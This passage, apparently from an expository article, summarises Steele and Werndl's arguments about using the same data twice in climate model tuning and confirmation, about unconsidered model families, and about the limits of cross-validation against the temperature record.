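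It is still a mistake to count the same evidence twice. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a rich guest of murder because of an expensive earring at the scene. Remembering the earring later gives the detective no reason to be more confident. Climate scientists could make this mistake if they chose a model partly because it matched the temperature record, and later presented the match as new evidence for it. When many people have adjusted a model over decades, it may be hard to tell how much of the record they have already taken into account.

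The three measurements also leave open whether a third family that nobody has considered would do better than the straight lines. Steele and Werndl think this possibility is a better reason for caution about climate models than the double use of data, because all the available models may share assumptions that will be wrong in the future.

Steele and Werndl's later work is more favourable to the usual rule. *Model-Selection Theory* concludes that the answer depends on which account of confirmation one accepts. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) finds that cross-validation upholds part of the rule. Climate scientists can cross-validate a model by leaving out a decade of the temperature record and trying to predict it from the rest. They cannot do the same for a decade with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, because the record does not contain one.
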